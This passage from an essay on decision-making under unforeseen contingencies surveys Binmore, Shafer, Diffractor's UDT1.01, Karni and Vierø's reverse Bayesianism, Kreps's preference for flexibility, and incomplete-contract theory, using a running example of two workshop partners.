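Binmore (2017) argues in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Bayesian decision theory, which derives from Savage, applies only in small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction between small and large worlds with two proverbs from Savage's book. A world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are bridges you can't cross until you come to them.

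Binmore's reason is that Savage's postulates require only consistency. They don't make anyone's beliefs accurate, and people sometimes have good reason to tolerate inconsistency. Physicists, for example, use both quantum theory and relativity, although the two conflict where they overlap. Binmore reads Savage as valuing consistency because it helps people improve their first impressions. They imagine each course events might take and ask what they would then believe. If the answers conflict, they adjust the ones they trust least until they are all consistent. A single prior can then summarise these judgments, and Bayes' rule recovers each of them when needed.

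On this account, the prior is only as good as the survey behind it. If something happens that the survey left out, the person hasn't yet thought about what to believe in that case, and it would be foolish to apply Bayes' rule instead of thinking. Binmore considers the theory as good a modelling tool as any and doesn't want to abandon it, but he denies that it is the only rational way to decide in every situation.

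The argument also applies to weights. Suppose the partners try out a ratio on A, B and a dozen imagined menus, and adjust it until they can accept every result. They then have good reason to trust it in those cases, but less reason to trust it in N, which they didn't test, especially if a ratio of 3 would have passed the same tests.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, gives small worlds a less demanding role. He holds that people construct small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences they use in them. On this view, an expected utility calculation is an argument by analogy, which compares a decision to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy may or may not be convincing, and sometimes another kind of argument is better. The analogy is good for A and B, where the partners know the menus and roughly how often each situation arises, but poor for the apprentice's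 illness, because no game of chance resembles learning that something matters.

Savage's followers can reply that one can always enlarge the list of states. In the omelet example, the cook may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. Savage replaced the two states, good egg and rotten egg, with four, by combining each with whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. This works well for any doubt that someone can put into words. Someone could also add a state called "something else happens" and give it a probability. But the partners couldn't say which options they would have in that state, so they couldn't work out what to do in it.

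However many situations an agent plans for, its own calculations produce results it hasn't planned for. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of LessWrong posts on updateless decision theory, distinguishes *plannable* observations from *unplanned* ones. An observation is plannable if the agent can decide in advance how to respond to it, and unplanned if the agent can't or simply didn't. The results of the calculations an agent makes to choose a policy are also observations, because different results would lead it to act differently. The agent could plan for these results too, but choosing the larger plan takes new calculations, whose results that plan doesn't cover.

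Information is useful even when nobody planned for it. With equal weights, partners who must make the same choice in A and B average a total of at most 2.5, while partners who look at the materials first get 4. A written plan also gets them 4, but only if it lists A and B. Diffractor therefore lets the agent use information it hadn't planned for, and suggests that an agent free to think on the spot should never do worse than it would by following some commitment based only on plannable observations. Under this approach, earlier commitments still count, but unexpectedly high stakes can outweigh them.

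### Revising beliefs when new possibilities appear

If nobody can list every state beforehand, people need a way to extend their beliefs when the list grows. Karni and Vierø (2010) propose one in *Reverse Bayesianism*. In their model, a state specifies what would result from every available act, so two acts and two possible results give four states. Adding a third possible result raises the number from four to nine, while adding a third act instead raises it from four to eight.

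A person can also discover that an act might have a result they had considered impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that mosquitoes carrying yellow fever were breeding in the bowls. In the model, learning about the mosquitoes gives a positive probability to states that had a probability of zero. As in the case of the burst pipe, Bayes' rule doesn't determine the new probabilities.

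Karni and Vierø's rule is that the old states keep their relative probabilities. If *s* and *t* are two states the person already considered possible, π is the old probability and π′ the new one, then

π′(*s*)/π′(*t*) = π(*s*)/π(*t*).

Suppose the partners gave A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and they now recognise N and give it 0.2. The remaining 0.8 is divided between A and B in the old proportions, so A gets 0.48 and B gets 0.32. If the partners later rule N out, Bayes' rule returns the probabilities of A and B to 0.6 and 0.4, which is why the rule for adding N is called reverse Bayesianism. If a new act splits an old state into several, the total probability of the new states replaces the old state's probability in these ratios.

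The rule doesn't determine how likely N is. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't determine the original prior either. They derive the rule from two main assumptions, that people keep the same ranking of lotteries over familiar results and the same preferences between acts that differ only in the old states. *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) shows that a version of the rule still holds even if people don't maximise expected utility.

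The rule helps the case for fixed weights. If what happens in N doesn't affect A or B, adding N multiplies the old part of the plan's weighted total by 0.8 and adds a separate term for N. The same weights still support the plan for A and B, so the partners need to discuss only N. A partner who wants to reopen the whole plan because of N has to explain how N affects A or B.

An unforeseen possibility sometimes changes the ratio between the probabilities of the old states. Suppose the partners thought A and B equally likely because their supplier sends wood as often as clay. They then realise that half the wood gets lost on the way. If A means that wood arrives, its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while B stays at 0.5. The ratio changes from 1:1 to 1:2 because all the probability of the new possibility comes from A. If A had meant that the supplier *sends* wood, its probability would have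 stayed at 0.5, divided between wood that arrives and wood that gets lost. So whether the old ratios stay the same depends partly on how people described the old states.

The assumption about familiar results is the one that fails when people discover a new value. Once the partners care about the apprentice's health, they may reverse their ranking of two results they have known for years. They could instead say that the old description of those results was incomplete and list them as new results that include the illness, but then the old ranking would no longer cover them.

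Binmore suggests a more cautious way to extend beliefs. The old events keep their probabilities, and each new event gets a lower and an upper probability. The lower is the probability of the largest old event it contains, and the upper is the probability of the smallest old event that contains it. Suppose A has a probability of 1/2 and turns out to cover three cases that nobody had distinguished: sound, damp and warped timber. Each case then has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1/2.

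Binmore evaluates a gamble using an average of the two figures. If the figures count equally, each kind of timber gets 1/4. The three kinds then add up to 3/4, although A as a whole still gets 1/2. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the probabilities of the three cases would add up to 1/2.

The difference matters because the argument for fixed weights adds up expected yields situation by situation. With figures like Binmore's, the total for A depends on how finely one divides A, so the partners can no longer assume that the best plan consists of the best choice in each situation. His method avoids inventing probabilities that nobody has grounds for, but it doesn't support the inference from whole policies to single situations.

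### Preparing for surprises

People who know that their list is incomplete can also allow for that in advance. Karni and Vierø (2016) model someone who expects to discover results they can't yet imagine. This person assigns a probability to making such a discovery and a utility to whatever the result turns out to be. The partners could similarly treat "something else happens" as a single prospect, good or bad on the whole. They could then work out how much money to keep in reserve, but still not who should get the day in N.

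The economist David Kreps started from what people choose instead of from what they can describe. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps 1979) considers someone who picks a menu now and an option from it later. Kreps assumed that adding options never makes a menu worse. He also assumed that if adding certain options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu that contains it brings none either. Such a person ranks menus as if the value of a menu *M* were

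*u*₁(best option in *M* by *u*₁) + *u*₂(best option in *M* by *u*₂) + …,

where *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are tastes the person might have when the time comes. In later work, Kreps used the same idea for contingencies that people can't describe.

Suppose the partners can put a workbench or a kiln in a spare corner, or leave it empty for a year. They can't say what might make one better than the other, but they act as if there were two equally likely futures, one where the workbench is worth 3 and the kiln nothing, and one where the values are reversed. Committing to either now is worth 1.5, while keeping both options open is worth 3, so they would give up as much as 1.5 to wait.

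We can't tell from the person's choices how likely each future is. A future with probability 1/2 and stakes of 3 has the same effect on the ranking of menus as one with probability 3/4 and stakes of 2. Savage's formula has the same ambiguity, but here the person can't resolve it by looking at the world, because the futures are only a way of describing the person's choices.

Flexibility has a drawback when people need to bind each other, since the second partner would use it to renegotiate in A. The partners can limit this problem by committing in advance to what they will do in A and B, and leaving only unlisted menus to be decided later. But the loser then has a reason to claim that today's menu isn't on the list, for example because the timber is slightly damp. The arrangement works only if they can usually agree on whether a situation is new.

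### Giving someone the right to decide

Firms face the same problem when they write contracts, since no contract covers everything that could happen. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership determines who decides in the cases a contract leaves out. The owner of a machine, for example, has the right to decide how to use it. This right affects behavior even before anything unforeseen happens, because people invest less in a joint project if someone else can decide what becomes of their work.

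For the partners, this could mean that whoever owns the workshop decides about unlisted menus. The table compares this arrangement with others when N and M are equally likely.

| Arrangement for unlisted menus | In N | In M | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing ratio of 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Standing ratio of 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 1.5) |
| Nash rule on the day | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) |
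| First partner decides | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| Partners toss a coin now for the right to decide | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) |

A right to decide does worse here than equal weights, but it's much easier to enforce. An outsider only has to know who owns the workshop to check whether the right person decided, whereas checking whether someone has followed equal weights requires knowing how much each partner would gain from the day.

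Payments can make up the difference. Suppose a unit is worth the same amount of money to both partners. In M, the day is worth 1 to the first partner and 2 to the second, so if the first has the right to decide, the second could buy the day for 1.5. The day then goes to whoever can make better use of it, and the right determines only who pays. If the partners toss a coin now for the right and later trade, splitting any gain equally, each expects 1. But money works here because it provides a fixed exchange rate between their gains, so the partners have in effect adopted equal weights.

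Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, challenged the idea that unforeseen events force people to leave contracts incomplete. Economists who used incomplete contracts to explain ownership usually assumed that the parties couldn't describe future events but could still work out what they expected to gain from owning something. Maskin and Tirole pointed out that parties who know the possible payoffs and their probabilities can often do without the descriptions, because they can agree now on a procedure for filling in the details later.

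In a simplified version, the partners agree to maximise an equally weighted sum of their utilities in any unlisted situation. When one arises, each separately writes down what the day would be worth to both of them. If the reports match, they apply the weights; otherwise, both lose a deposit. The second partner might want to exaggerate in N, but gains nothing by it as long as the first reports truthfully. The full procedure is more elaborate because it must also prevent the two from agreeing on a false report. The partners need to foresee only how much might be at stake, so fixed weights can cover situations that they can't describe in advance.

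The result also requires that the parties either be able to rule out renegotiation or be averse to risk. If the partners' reports don't match, both would rather take back their deposits and start again. If they expect to do so, the threat of losing the deposit no longer keeps them honest. Defenders of incomplete contracts have pressed this point, since real parties can seldom stop themselves from renegotiating when both would gain.

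Maskin and Tirole's procedure also can't cover the apprentice's illness. The partners could not foresee payoffs of that kind, because they didn't yet count the apprentice's health as a payoff. They could have settled in advance who would set the weight of a new value. For example, they might have chosen a friend with no stake in either trade, and agreed to keep the old ratio between their own gains until the friend had decided.
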